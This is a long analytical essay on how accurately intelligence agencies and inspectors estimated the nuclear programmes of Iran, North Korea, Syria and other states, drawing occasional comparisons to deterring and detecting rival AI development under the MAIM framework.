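Trump declared that the enrichment sites had been "completely and totally obliterated". Within days, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) of the Associated Press reported that an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency found the strikes had set the program back only a few months. An official who described the assessment to NPR said that damage to critical infrastructure was "limited" (MPR News, *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back*, 2025). The CIA's director then said that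 rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon settled on an estimate of up to two years. By September, Albright's institute had concluded that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left no identifiable route to weapons-grade uranium at the three plants (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

Some of these judgements conflict less than they seem to. Rebuilding an industry of 20,000 centrifuges might well take years, but with its 60% stock Iran needed only one or two cascades for a bomb. Slattery and colleagues report that American agencies put the time to a bomb at three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards. That delay of about six months is much closer to the leaked assessment than to the president's description.

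### Losing sight of the uranium

According to Rauf, inspectors spent more than 1,000 person-days a year in Iran before the war. Iran's parliament then passed a law restricting cooperation, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran had already told the agency that it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, without saying what they were. Iran's uranium enriched to 60% would fit into as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long.

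The agency also missed its chance to see a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June, the day the agency's board formally censured Iran. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting, 17 months later, that it still did not know exactly where the plant was, what state it was in or whether it held nuclear material. The four-week calculation could apply if the plant contained even one working cascade, but if it was an empty hall, Iran would first have to install centrifuges.

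Satellite images could not replace inspections. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. It could not confirm the purpose of the activity at Natanz and Fordow without going inside, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The vehicles at Isfahan might have been bringing equipment for a new plant, recovering the uranium or blocking the entrances against another raid.

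### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the day after that report, and killed Khamenei in the first hours. On 4 March Trump told congressional leaders that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) compares this claim with statements by his own officials and the inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, had said the day before Trump's claim that the agency had no evidence of Iran building a bomb. Gabbard said in written testimony on 18 March that Iran had made no effort since the previous June to rebuild its enrichment capability.

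Gabbard did not read that passage aloud. She told senators that Iran had been "trying to recover" from severe damage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and said she had skipped parts to save time. The two versions could both be true, since a country can intend to recover without having started, but they leave very different impressions. When a senator asked whether the agencies had judged Iran an imminent nuclear threat, she replied that only the president could decide what was imminent.

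No published evidence supports the two-week figure as a forecast of a finished weapon. It could be defensible as a breakout time if Iran had working cascades and could reach its uranium, but Gabbard testified in writing that the entrances to bombed underground sites had been buried and sealed.

The agencies were more confident than the inspectors about where the uranium was. Gabbard testified that they had high confidence that they knew where Iran's nuclear material was. *Trump Seeks Deal With Iran to End War* (Davenport, 2026) contrasts this with Grossi's warning that Iran might be using decoy canisters. Grossi thought that somewhat more than 200 kilograms of the 60% uranium, about half the stock, was at Isfahan. Knowing where the uranium was did not make it easy to destroy. In 2025 American forces had collapsed the tunnel entrances at Isfahan because the tunnels were too deep to bomb. In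 the first four weeks of the new war, neither country struck Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz.

By May, after two months of war and an April truce, the American estimate was still nine months to a year. Most American strikes had targeted conventional forces. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst who had led assessments of the programme, told Reuters that Iran probably still had all its nuclear material. Albright thought Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb, a real effect but one no outsider can measure.

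Diplomacy did not bring the inspectors back to the bombed sites. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, and Trump announced that Iran had accepted nuclear inspections. But Tehran said it had no plans to allow them at damaged sites, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). By July the two sides were exchanging fire again. That summer, Western officials thought Iran was more likely to be secretly pursuing a nuclear weapon than before the first strikes, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Yeshiva World's *Threat Of Iran Pursuing Nuclear Weapons Higher Now Than Before War*.

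In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the IAEA's board that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) adds that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. On 4 December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump had said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Missiles and air defences are easier to watch than uranium in a tunnel, and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to present Katz with Iran assessment* reported the same day that Israeli leaders wanted to consider acting before Iran could rebuild them.

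### Did watching settle anything?

Until June 2025, inspections had largely settled how much fissile material Iran had. American, Israeli and IAEA estimates all relied on the same inspections and agreed closely on how many bombs the material could make. The remaining dispute was mostly about intent, but also about timing. Nobody was inspecting the work that turns uranium into a weapon, so estimates of how long it would take ranged from a few months to three years. The strikes then made the amount of fissile material uncertain again. As in Iraq after the raid on Osirak, the attackers destroyed the buildings they could see and afterwards knew less about what was left.

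Hendrycks and Khoja published their comparison of MAIM with American action against Iran three months after the first strikes. Parts of the record support the comparison. Iran stopped its large weapons effort in 2003 under outside pressure, stayed within a measurable limit in 2012 and 2013, and had not built a bomb by the time of the attack. Threats may well have helped keep Iran from building one, but it still came within weeks of having the material.

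The comparison with Iran is less encouraging about what happens at the threshold. Iran had stopped at a point where its nuclear capability was alarming but it had not yet decided whether to build a weapon. The United States attacked it twice at that stage, though US agencies had not publicly found that Iran had decided to build one. In AI, the equivalent would be a laboratory able to start an intelligence recursion, in a country whose leaders had not decided whether to allow it. Even if a rival's spies reported both facts correctly, its government would still have to guess what those leaders would do next.

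## North Korea: hidden enrichment and an underestimated missile programme

Iran stopped short of building a bomb, but North Korea tested one in October 2006. The CIA had recognised 22 years earlier that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear research centre, could make plutonium for weapons. American agencies usually judged the programme's direction correctly but were much less reliable about its progress. They also missed an enrichment plant in the middle of a site that satellites photographed regularly.

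### One or two bombs

The CIA warned policymakers about the reactor in April 1984, but for the rest of the decade its analysts allowed that it might be for electricity. Torrey Froscher, who once led the CIA's analysis of nuclear proliferation, explains in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019) why the evidence was hard to interpret. A plant for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel, looked like a sign of a weapons programme, but the operators would have had to reprocess Yongbyon's fuel anyway because its magnesium-alloy casing corrodes in storage ponds. The reactor also resembled Calder Hall, which Britain built in the 1950s to make both electricity and plutonium for bombs.

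By the end of 1991 the agencies were treating a North Korean weapons programme as an established fact. The papers released so far contain no new technical finding that would explain the change. Froscher suspects that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme that year had made analysts afraid of underestimating another one. They were right about North Korea, though the same fear later helped mislead them about Iraq. Soviet and East European archives show that North Korea was hinting to China about its interest in nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s.

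Analysts began with the reactor to estimate how much plutonium North Korea might have. A reactor of this kind makes very roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so 20 megawatts for 300 days gives about 6 kilograms. But outsiders did not know how steadily the reactor had run since it entered service in January 1986, how much fuel the operators had removed, or how much plutonium they had recovered from it. The operators' best opportunity to remove fuel was a 70-day shutdown in 1989. NRDC's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* reports that the State Department thought North Korea had obtained 6 to 8 kilograms of plutonium, while the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought it had obtained 8 to 9. Foreign analysts' estimates went as high as 24. At about 5 kilograms per bomb, the American estimates were enough for one bomb or, with a very good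 design, two.

IAEA inspectors first visited Yongbyon in May 1992. North Korea told them it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, but the samples they took, which American laboratories helped analyse, did not fit that account. American satellite pictures also showed what looked like camouflaged waste sites, whose contents might have revealed the true amount. North Korea refused to let inspectors into the sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

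That November the American agencies judged the chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs to be "better than even". The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, dissented. Senior officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Concludes N. Korea Has A-Bomb, Paper Says* acknowledged that the judgement was based on how much plutonium North Korea could have made and not on conclusive proof. Albright (1994) warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted to underestimate the threat. Three officials who had worked on North Korea policy later complained of "precision without accuracy".

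The wording also changed over the years. The Arms Control Association found that some official papers said North Korea had produced one or two weapons, while a CIA report of January 2003 said only that it had enough plutonium for them. The 2006 nuclear test did not show whether North Korea already had weapons in 1993, because by 2006 it had separated enough plutonium for another four or five. *Why the US Gets North Korea Wrong* (RealClearWorld, 2012) reported that American intelligence still did not know how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1991.

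### The uranium accusation

In spring 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor's fuel, which contained the plutonium for those four or five bombs. In October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. It froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The two governments put off the question of the earlier plutonium until construction of the power reactors was well advanced, which never happened.

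Once inspectors were at Yongbyon, American agencies began looking for secret nuclear work elsewhere. The DIA was convinced that North Korea would cheat, and in 1998 it judged a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri to be a copy of the Yongbyon plutonium plants. North Korea let Americans inspect the complex in May 1999 in return for food aid, which Froscher puts at 400,000 tons. The Americans found that the complex contained no reactor or reprocessing plant and was unsuitable for either.

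North Korea was in fact cheating, but with uranium, having obtained centrifuges and designs from the Khan network. In summer 2002 American agencies learned that it had sharply increased its purchases of parts, and by September they had concluded that it had moved from research to a production programme. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

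James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, had confronted the North Koreans in Pyongyang that October. They denied the charge, then made an ambiguous statement that the Americans took as an admission. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. In December North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and began reloading the reactor, and by June 2003 it had reprocessed the fuel that inspectors had been monitoring since 1994.

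The agreement was in trouble before 2002. Congress disliked paying for the oil, the power reactors were years late, and North Korea thought it had received few of the promised benefits. Even so, the break came at a bad time for Washington. The United States confronted North Korea over uranium that might be available in a few years, and within months North Korea had usable plutonium.

The agencies later became less sure that the uranium programme was still going. In February 2007, soon after negotiators reached a new agreement with North Korea, a senator asked about the programme, which had ended the previous agreement. Joseph DeTrani, who oversaw intelligence on North Korea, replied that the agencies still believed it existed, "at the mid-confidence level", according to a transcript on freekorea.us' *Joe DiTrani on the Not-Quite-Agreed Framework and N. Korea's Uranium Program*. They still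 had high confidence that North Korea had bought the equipment.

Even the scale of those purchases was uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program* quotes Kelly as saying that North Korea had possessed well over a thousand centrifuges since about 1998. Pakistan's president acknowledged that the Khan network had supplied 12 to 20 complete centrifuges, along with designs and components. A former State Department official thought North Korea had imported parts for 3,000 to 5,000, but no one had publicly identified a working enrichment plant.

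### Hecker's visit

On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, to the second floor of a building at Yongbyon. He had expected a few small groups of centrifuges at most. Through the windows he saw two long halls filled with rows of them, and a control room that would have suited a modern American factory. His hosts told him that the building held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, and that construction had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days before his visit.

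Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, gives the plant's claimed capacity as 8,000 separative work units a year. That would be enough to fuel a small power reactor that North Korea was building nearby or, if operators rearranged the pipework, to produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. That much uranium is enough for between one and two bombs, by the measure used earlier for Iran. Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running. He thought the plant was designed mainly for civilian power, though operators could readily convert it to make highly enriched uranium.

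Outsiders had missed it because the North Koreans had rebuilt the inside of an existing building. Hecker had been in that building in February 2008, when it was part of a factory for making reactor fuel rods. In September 2009, after denying for years that it was enriching uranium, North Korea announced in a letter to the United Nations that it had succeeded in doing so. Hecker's slides, *Return trip to North Korea* (2010), quote one official as telling him, "No one believed us when we announced this in 2009 - including you, Dr. Hecker."

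Hecker's visit partly vindicated the 2002 judgement. North Korea had wanted to enrich uranium on a production scale and, unlike Libya, it had used what it bought. *Did North Korea Cheat?* (Harrison 2005) had questioned the American accusation, but the visit made an innocent explanation much harder to believe. However, the CIA had also described a specific plant already under construction, which cannot have been the one Hecker saw. Either construction took far longer than the CIA expected or there was an earlier plant somewhere else.

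The speed of the work is some evidence that North Korea had an earlier plant. Getting cascades of this size running usually takes much longer than the 19 months the North Koreans claimed, so they may have practised elsewhere. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, add that the centrifuges appeared more advanced than those Iran had installed in large numbers, and that if the North Koreans were telling the truth, they had done better than Iran in less time.

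The evidence was thin, so the agencies were right in 2007 to lower their confidence and admit that they did not know how far North Korea had progressed. But anyone who took their lower confidence to mean that the programme was small was wrong. Hecker and most other outside analysts also expected far fewer than 2,000 centrifuges. After the visit, Hecker worried most that a plant as large or larger might be making bomb material at another site, since nobody had noticed this one at the most closely watched place in the country.

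### The missiles of 2017

When Donald Trump took office in January 2017, intelligence agencies told his administration that it had about four years to stop North Korea from building a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by WRAL, shows how quickly that forecast went out of date. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile on 4 July 2017 and another a few weeks later. In September it set off a bomb about 15 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It was probably North Korea's first hydrogen bomb, which officials had been told was years away. In November it tested a missile with a range of about 8,100 miles, enough to reach anywhere in the United States.

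Earlier forecasts had come closer:

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | National Intelligence Council | Nuclear missile able to hit American cities, "most likely" by 2015 |
| Early 2011 | Robert Gates, secretary of defence | Able to fire a long-range missile within five years |
| Early 2017 | Agencies briefing the new administration | Unable to strike the continental United States until 2020, perhaps 2022 |
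| July 2017 | DIA | Reliable, nuclear-capable intercontinental missile as early as 2018 |

The DIA's new date was two years earlier than the previous consensus, according to The Washington Post's *North Korea makes alarming progress*. The agency changed it in response to tests that had already taken place. The new date was also for a harder step than a successful flight. By then, the missile would have moved from prototype to assembly line, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.S. shortens N. Korea's ICBM timeline*.

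The agencies had clearly misjudged the pace of testing, but they may not have been wrong about when North Korea would have a reliable weapon. A warhead has to survive the heat of re-entry, and the general commanding America's nuclear forces admitted that he did not know when North Korea would manage this. Hecker thought it needed at least two more years and several more tests. A spokesman for the director of national intelligence insisted that the agencies had seen the tests coming and North Korea's abilities were within the range they had projected.

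Intelligence officials nevertheless admitted that they had made two mistaken assumptions. They had expected North Korea to take about as long to master rocket science as other countries had during the Cold War. Their predecessors had similarly used the American timetable to predict when Stalin would have a bomb. But North Korea had computer models those countries had lacked, as well as foreign help. The new missiles used an engine based on an old Soviet design, and officials believed that a handful of freelance experts from the former Soviet Union were working in North Korea. One official said that such designs fit on a thumb drive. The agencies had also underestimated Kim Jong Un, who gave the programme a much higher priority than his father or grandfather had.

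The failures of 2016 contributed to their mistake. North Korea carried out more than two dozen missile tests that year, and seven of its eight intermediate-range Musudan missiles blew up or broke apart, so the programme looked from outside as if it was in trouble. But engineers learn what to fix from frequent tests, and Kim had other missiles in development. He stopped the Musudan tests in October 2016 and moved to the new engine, which worked the following May.

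American sabotage may have caused some of the failures, though former officials could not say whether it did. If it did, it may have pushed Kim to switch to the better engine, or he may have been planning the change all along. A government that secretly damages a rival's project can easily conclude that the whole programme has failed when only a prototype has.

Intelligence collection was also poor. For years, satellites that might have watched North Korea were used to protect American troops in the Middle East. North Korean scientists seldom travelled abroad, where foreign services could recruit them, and the country had few computer networks to break into.

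### The reactor in Syria

North Korea also helped Syria build a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. Syria began building it in about 2001, but American agencies did not identify it as a reactor until spring 2007. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) explains that by 2003 analysts thought contacts between North Korean nuclear staff and senior Syrians were probably about nuclear work, but did not know where it was taking place. Reports in 2005 pointed to eastern Syria, and a search of satellite images turned up a large unidentified building.

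From outside, the building didn't look like a reactor, because thin outer walls and a false roof hid a shape much like Yongbyon's, and no cooling or large electricity supply was visible. In spring 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building. The briefers would not name the source, but *The New York Times* reported that the head of Israel's Mossad had brought photographs of the reactor to the White House. Analysts matched the windows and doors in the photographs to those in satellite pictures, and found that the tubes in the reactor's top were arranged like those at Yongbyon. By August the Syrians had finished all the work visible from outside, and the reactor could have started at any time.

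The agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor, medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. The officials stressed that they did believe this last judgement, since the reactor had no power lines, was poorly suited to research and seemed to have no use except making plutonium for bombs. They rated their confidence as low because they had limited evidence and had found no reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, nor any work on weapon design. One official called this care in stating confidence a lesson from previous experience, and it was an improvement on the Iraq estimate of 2002.

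The Bush administration considered diplomacy backed by a threat of force. Israel saw a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, and did not want to leave a nearly finished reactor standing while the Americans tried to negotiate. Its aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel. The two governments had shared intelligence on the reactor, so their different fears explain their choices better than any difference in information.

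Syria demolished the remains, buried the site and denied that it had housed a reactor. The White House (2008) said this cover-up made it more confident that the reactor was not intended for peaceful purposes, but this evidence came too late to inform the decision to attack. American officials kept quiet for seven months because they feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate.

### Why the United States did not strike North Korea

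Israel destroyed al-Kibar within months of identifying it, but the United States never attacked the Yongbyon reactor, which it had recognised nearly two years before the reactor entered service. For most of the 1980s, American analysts thought the reactor's purpose might be peaceful, and senior officials were paying more attention to the Soviet bloc. By the time they became alarmed, a strike already looked unattractive. Deseret News' *Dilemma Deepens Over N. Korea's Nuclear Status* (1993) reported that the Pentagon objected because an attack could start a war and because nobody knew where North Korea had hidden its plutonium or its bomb. Bombing Yongbyon could have stopped North Korea from making more plutonium there, but would have left it with whatever it had already hidden.

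Both problems worsened over time. By 2018 most American agencies thought North Korea had 20 or 30 nuclear weapons, while the DIA thought it had more than 50. An attacker would have to find nearly all of them, along with the missiles, before North Korea could use them, and a war might kill millions in South Korea and Japan. Trump ordered plans for attacks of several sizes, including a limited "punch in the nose", but his aides worried that any of them could start a wider conflict.

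Better intelligence would have resolved only one of the Pentagon's objections. Knowing where every bomb was would have made a strike more likely to succeed, but North Korea could still have retaliated with conventional weapons. Israel could believe that attacking Syria would harm it much less than waiting, but the United States had much less reason to believe the same about North Korea, even when it was certain that the weapons existed. The United States and China would be in a similar position over AI, since each could do enormous damage to the other in retaliation.

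The United States also tried covert sabotage, one of the lower steps on MAIM's escalation ladder. Under President Bush it disrupted North Korea's supply of parts, and under President Obama it increased cyber and electronic attacks on the missile programme. These efforts may have slowed North Korea but did not stop it.

Even a government unwilling to attack North Korea could have used an accurate warning to strengthen missile defences and enforce sanctions. Some former Obama officials concede that the mistaken missile forecast reduced the pressure to do both.

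## How accurate nuclear estimates have been overall

American agencies expected a Soviet bomb years too late and a Libyan one too early, and they were wrong about Iraq twice, once underestimating its programme and once overestimating it. These cases are well known partly because the estimates were wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often estimates are right. Researchers who have assessed the accuracy of larger parts of the record disagree even about whether agencies more often overestimate or underestimate a nuclear programme.

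### Three counts

*Misestimation* (2014), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, is one count of how often US estimates of nuclear programmes were right. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It concludes that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine profile of Montgomery, puts the overestimates at nine out of 16, including Libya, Iran and North Korea. Montgomery and Mount tested explanations based on policy, culture, organisations and institutions, and found that policy contributed most to the errors.

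Montgomery used North Korea as an example of policy distorting intelligence. American warnings about a uranium programme grew stronger as relations worsened in the early 2000s. In 2010 he thought those warnings dubious, but Siegfried Hecker's visit to Yongbyon that November showed they had been at least partly right. The fact that estimates shifted with policy is therefore weak evidence of distortion.

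Alexander Bollfrass, another political scientist, reached nearly the opposite result when he compared American, British, and West and East German estimates from the Cold War. In Good Authority, he reported that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European services got half of theirs wrong. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

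Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored close to 200 judgements by American agencies from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. A judgement counted as correct if the agencies gave better than even odds to something that then happened in the period they named, or worse than even odds to something that did not. Close to 80% were correct overall, but accuracy rose sharply in the early years. Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* gives the share correct as 39% in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. Of the 14 things the agencies treated as certain in the 1950s estimates, six happened, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s estimates.

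These results conflict less than they seem to. Montgomery counted countries, while Bollfrass and Miller counted estimates. If an agency described a country accurately nine times and exaggerated once, it might score 90% by Bollfrass's method, while Montgomery's might still count that country as an overestimate. The studies also cover different periods. In Miller's sample, 18 of the 22 errors from 1957 and 1958 were false alarms, many about friendly countries such as Japan, Italy and Sweden. Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio covers only later estimates, and his Cold War documents end before the mistakes about Libya and the second mistake about Iraq.

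The high scores also come largely from countries that were easier to assess than a hostile, secretive rival would be. Miller's sample leaves out the Soviet Union, Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea. West Germany and Japan make up a fifth of it, and a correct judgement that Portugal would not build a bomb counts as much as a correct warning about China. Miller also had to exclude about a fifth of the judgements because they used words like "could" or "might", so no outcome could have proved them wrong. But when the agencies predicted in the 1960s that a country would seek nuclear weapons, they were right 84% of the time, so their accuracy did not come only from predicting that countries would not.

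### Knowing about a programme but missing the test

A correct forecast can still be of little use. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) describes a British forecast from 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India set off its first nuclear explosion five years and four months later. The British had also promised at least six months' warning of most kinds of test, though they allowed that India might prepare a simple demonstration in secret. They gave no warning of the explosion.

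American analysts did a little better. In August 1972 they saw a roughly even chance that India would conduct a nuclear test in the next several years, and they expected India to call it peaceful, which it did. But when drilling began at the test site in spring 1974, they thought it was a search for water or oil (Hansen 2011, *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*).

Keith Hansen, who used to help write American national intelligence estimates, concludes that the agencies have been right about nuclear programmes more often than not. He relies heavily on *Spying on the Bomb*, Jeffrey Richelson's history of American nuclear intelligence from Nazi Germany onwards. Hansen's examples suggest the agencies were better at noticing a programme than at measuring it. By 1960 the CIA thought Israel's Dimona site was probably for weapons. But in the 1980s American estimates put Israel's arsenal at 20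 to 30 bombs, until Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, revealed evidence of between 100 and 200.

Experts with access to the same history can disagree about how accurate estimates were. Hansen thinks American analysts knew almost as much about Pakistan's programme as Pakistani scientists did, but Bollfrass lists Pakistan among the countries whose progress American analysts underestimated.

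### What inspectors missed

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the separate record of inspectors and treaty monitors under three groups of agreements: those to stop countries acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian forces, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each group has had no known major failure. In the first group, that system is IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier for inspectors to investigate sites a country has not declared.

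The IAEA's older system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. But Baker writes that every weapons programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before producing a weapon.

That record depends on how Baker counts. A programme that inspectors missed still counts as discovered if someone else found it, as happened in Iraq after a war. An abandoned programme counts even if nobody ever detected it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their bombs do not count as failures of its inspections. Neither do the six that South Africa built in the 1980s, before it joined. Baker drew his track records mainly from reports by the IAEA itself and by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit.

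The strong systems have also had few tests. Baker knows of at most a few serious attempts to cheat under each. If there were three, a system that catches only half of all cheating would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching them all.

Better inspections do seem to make estimates more accurate, however. Bollfrass found that intelligence was more accurate where IAEA safeguards were stricter, since secret work is harder to hide with inspectors in the country. Intelligence services also help the inspectors. *Replication Data for The Disclosure Dilemma* links better protection of secrets at the IAEA to governments sharing more intelligence with it and to fewer suspected nuclear sites.

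Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, observe that nuclear detection has advanced in bursts, each after a crisis. The Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's programme, and closer analysis of trade and shipping followed the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. A state relying on detection to stop a rival's first bid for superintelligence might have no earlier failure to learn from.

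### Five countries compared

The estimates for the five countries went wrong in both directions, and by very different amounts.

| Estimate | What was true | Error | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949: first bomb most likely in mid-1953 | Test in August 1949 | Nearly 4 years too late | Radioactive dust from the test |
| Iraq, 1990: first bomb in the late 1990s | Perhaps possible between 1993 and the mid-1990s | About 2 to 6 years too late | Inspections after the Gulf War |
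| Iraq, 2002: programme restarted, bomb between 2007 and 2009 | Programme ended in 1991 | False alarm, 11 years after the programme ended | Search after the 2003 invasion |
| Libya, 2001: bomb possible from 2007 | No finished cascade by December 2003 | Too early by an unknown number of years | Libya's disclosure and inspections |
| Iran, 1992: bomb possible by 2000 | No working cascade until 2006 | At least 6 years too early | Time, then inspections from 2003 |
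| Iran, 2007: enough uranium for a bomb possible between 2010 and 2015 | Iran gained the capacity in that period | None | Nothing to correct |
| North Korea, 2002: uranium plant running by about 2005 | First plant seen in 2010, newly finished | About 5 years too early, unless an older plant stayed hidden | Hecker's visit |
| North Korea, 2017: no nuclear strike on the continental United States before 2020 | Missile with enough range flew in November 2017 | At least 2 years too late for the missile, unsettled for the warhead | Test flights |

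The one accurate estimate was about how soon a country could make fissile material in a plant that inspectors visited. The worst estimate, on Iraq in 2002, was about a programme that analysts could not see and that inspectors had not visited for almost four years.

### What caused the errors

Analysts often assumed that a rival would follow their own country's path. They assumed the Soviets could not build a bomb faster than the United States had during the war, and later expected North Korea to master rockets at the pace of the Cold War powers. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes a forecast from the missile gap years that the Soviets would build 500 missiles a year, which was based on what the American economy could have produced. The same habit made the Soviet bomb seem too distant and the missile force too big, so an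 analyst who knows about it still cannot tell which way to adjust. The main error in 1949, however, came from the uranium figures.

Worst-case thinking fits the alarming estimates better. *Watching the Bear*, CIA's collection on its Soviet analysis, says it seemed prudent because an underestimate could bring defeat, while analysts believed an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. Such thinking helps explain the 2007 date for Libya, the earliest possible one, and the confidence about Iraq in 2002. But it can't explain the three estimates that predicted a weapon later than it arrived.

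Iraq provides good evidence of overcorrection. Analysts were surprised in 1991 by how advanced its nuclear program had been, and that surprise contributed to their false alarm in 2002. Bollfrass found a milder case in India, where analysts failed to predict the 1974 test and then overstated the country's interest in a nuclear arsenal, partly to compensate. Yet Miller attributes the great improvement in estimates around 1960 to learning from early failures. Agencies may have learned better in that period because they had been wrong about many countries at once. Reviewing many errors can teach more than being surprised by one, and the CIA reviewed its whole 1958 forecast two years later.

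Hidden foreign help sped up the Soviet bomb programme and probably North Korea's missile programme. According to Hansen, American intelligence did not learn of Iran's growing dealings with Khan until 2000. Bollfrass found that agencies are less accurate about programmes that import a lot, even though imports might seem easy to trace. British and American intelligence had watched Khan early in his career but still underestimated Pakistan.

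Montgomery, by contrast, warns against overestimating the effect of foreign help. Libya and Iraq both had a great deal of it and failed, and he argues that parts bought in secret are often so bad that they do more harm than good. Help speeds up a programme only if its staff can use what they receive. Soviet physicists had the skills to do so, but Libyan technicians didn't.

Poor knowledge of a rival's competence therefore explains more of the errors in the table than any other single cause. Analysts underrated Soviet and North Korean engineers and overrated Libyan ones, though in each case they knew something about what the project needed or had bought. Iraq is the main exception, because the agencies were wrong about whether it had a coordinated programme at all.

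Some historians blame poor estimates on how governments organise their intelligence work. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises Vince Houghton's argument that American intelligence judged Nazi Germany's bomb project well because General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, controlled the whole intelligence effort, while nobody had the same control over intelligence on the Soviet project. Central control may have helped, but Groves himself expected the Soviets to need 20 years, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, and they took four.

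### The cases nobody can count

All these scores are based on known cases, and the missing cases distort them in different directions. Failures are better documented than successes because, as Bollfrass points out, parliaments and journalists investigate mistakes but not correct estimates. Governments also have reason to keep some successes secret, because publishing them could expose a source.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Hansen describes how India prepared nuclear tests in 1982 and 1995 but held back each time after learning that the United States knew. Someone who checked only whether India tested would count a prediction of either test as wrong. In 1998 India worked at night, buried its cables and returned vehicles to the same parking places by morning, and American intelligence gave no warning of the explosions.

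The record leaves out programmes that nobody ever discovered, so it looks better than it is. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* explains how easily finished weapons could stay hidden. A house-sized building could hold hundreds of them, and their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, even without shielding. The surest way to find such a store is to be told by someone who knows about it.

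When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs, it gave inspectors its production records and access to its former staff. Even so, the inspectors could account for its highly enriched uranium only to within 25 kilograms, about 5% of the total and roughly enough for one bomb.

Outsiders can miss much of a programme even when they know it exists. *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure* (Albright and Burkhard, 2021) lists 20 main sites of the weapons effort that Iran ran until 2003. Nine were completely unknown until Israel stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Without the theft, any count of what intelligence had missed would leave out those nine.

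No complete list shows how long states usually keep nuclear plants secret. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* covers 253 plants, marks those possibly built in secret, and records when they were built and operated. Measuring how quickly foreign agencies found them would also require the date of each discovery, which the agencies rarely publish. After the surprises in North Korea and Syria, Bruce Riedel, a former CIA expert on proliferation, said "we found these at the last moment, if we found them at all," according to the Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*.

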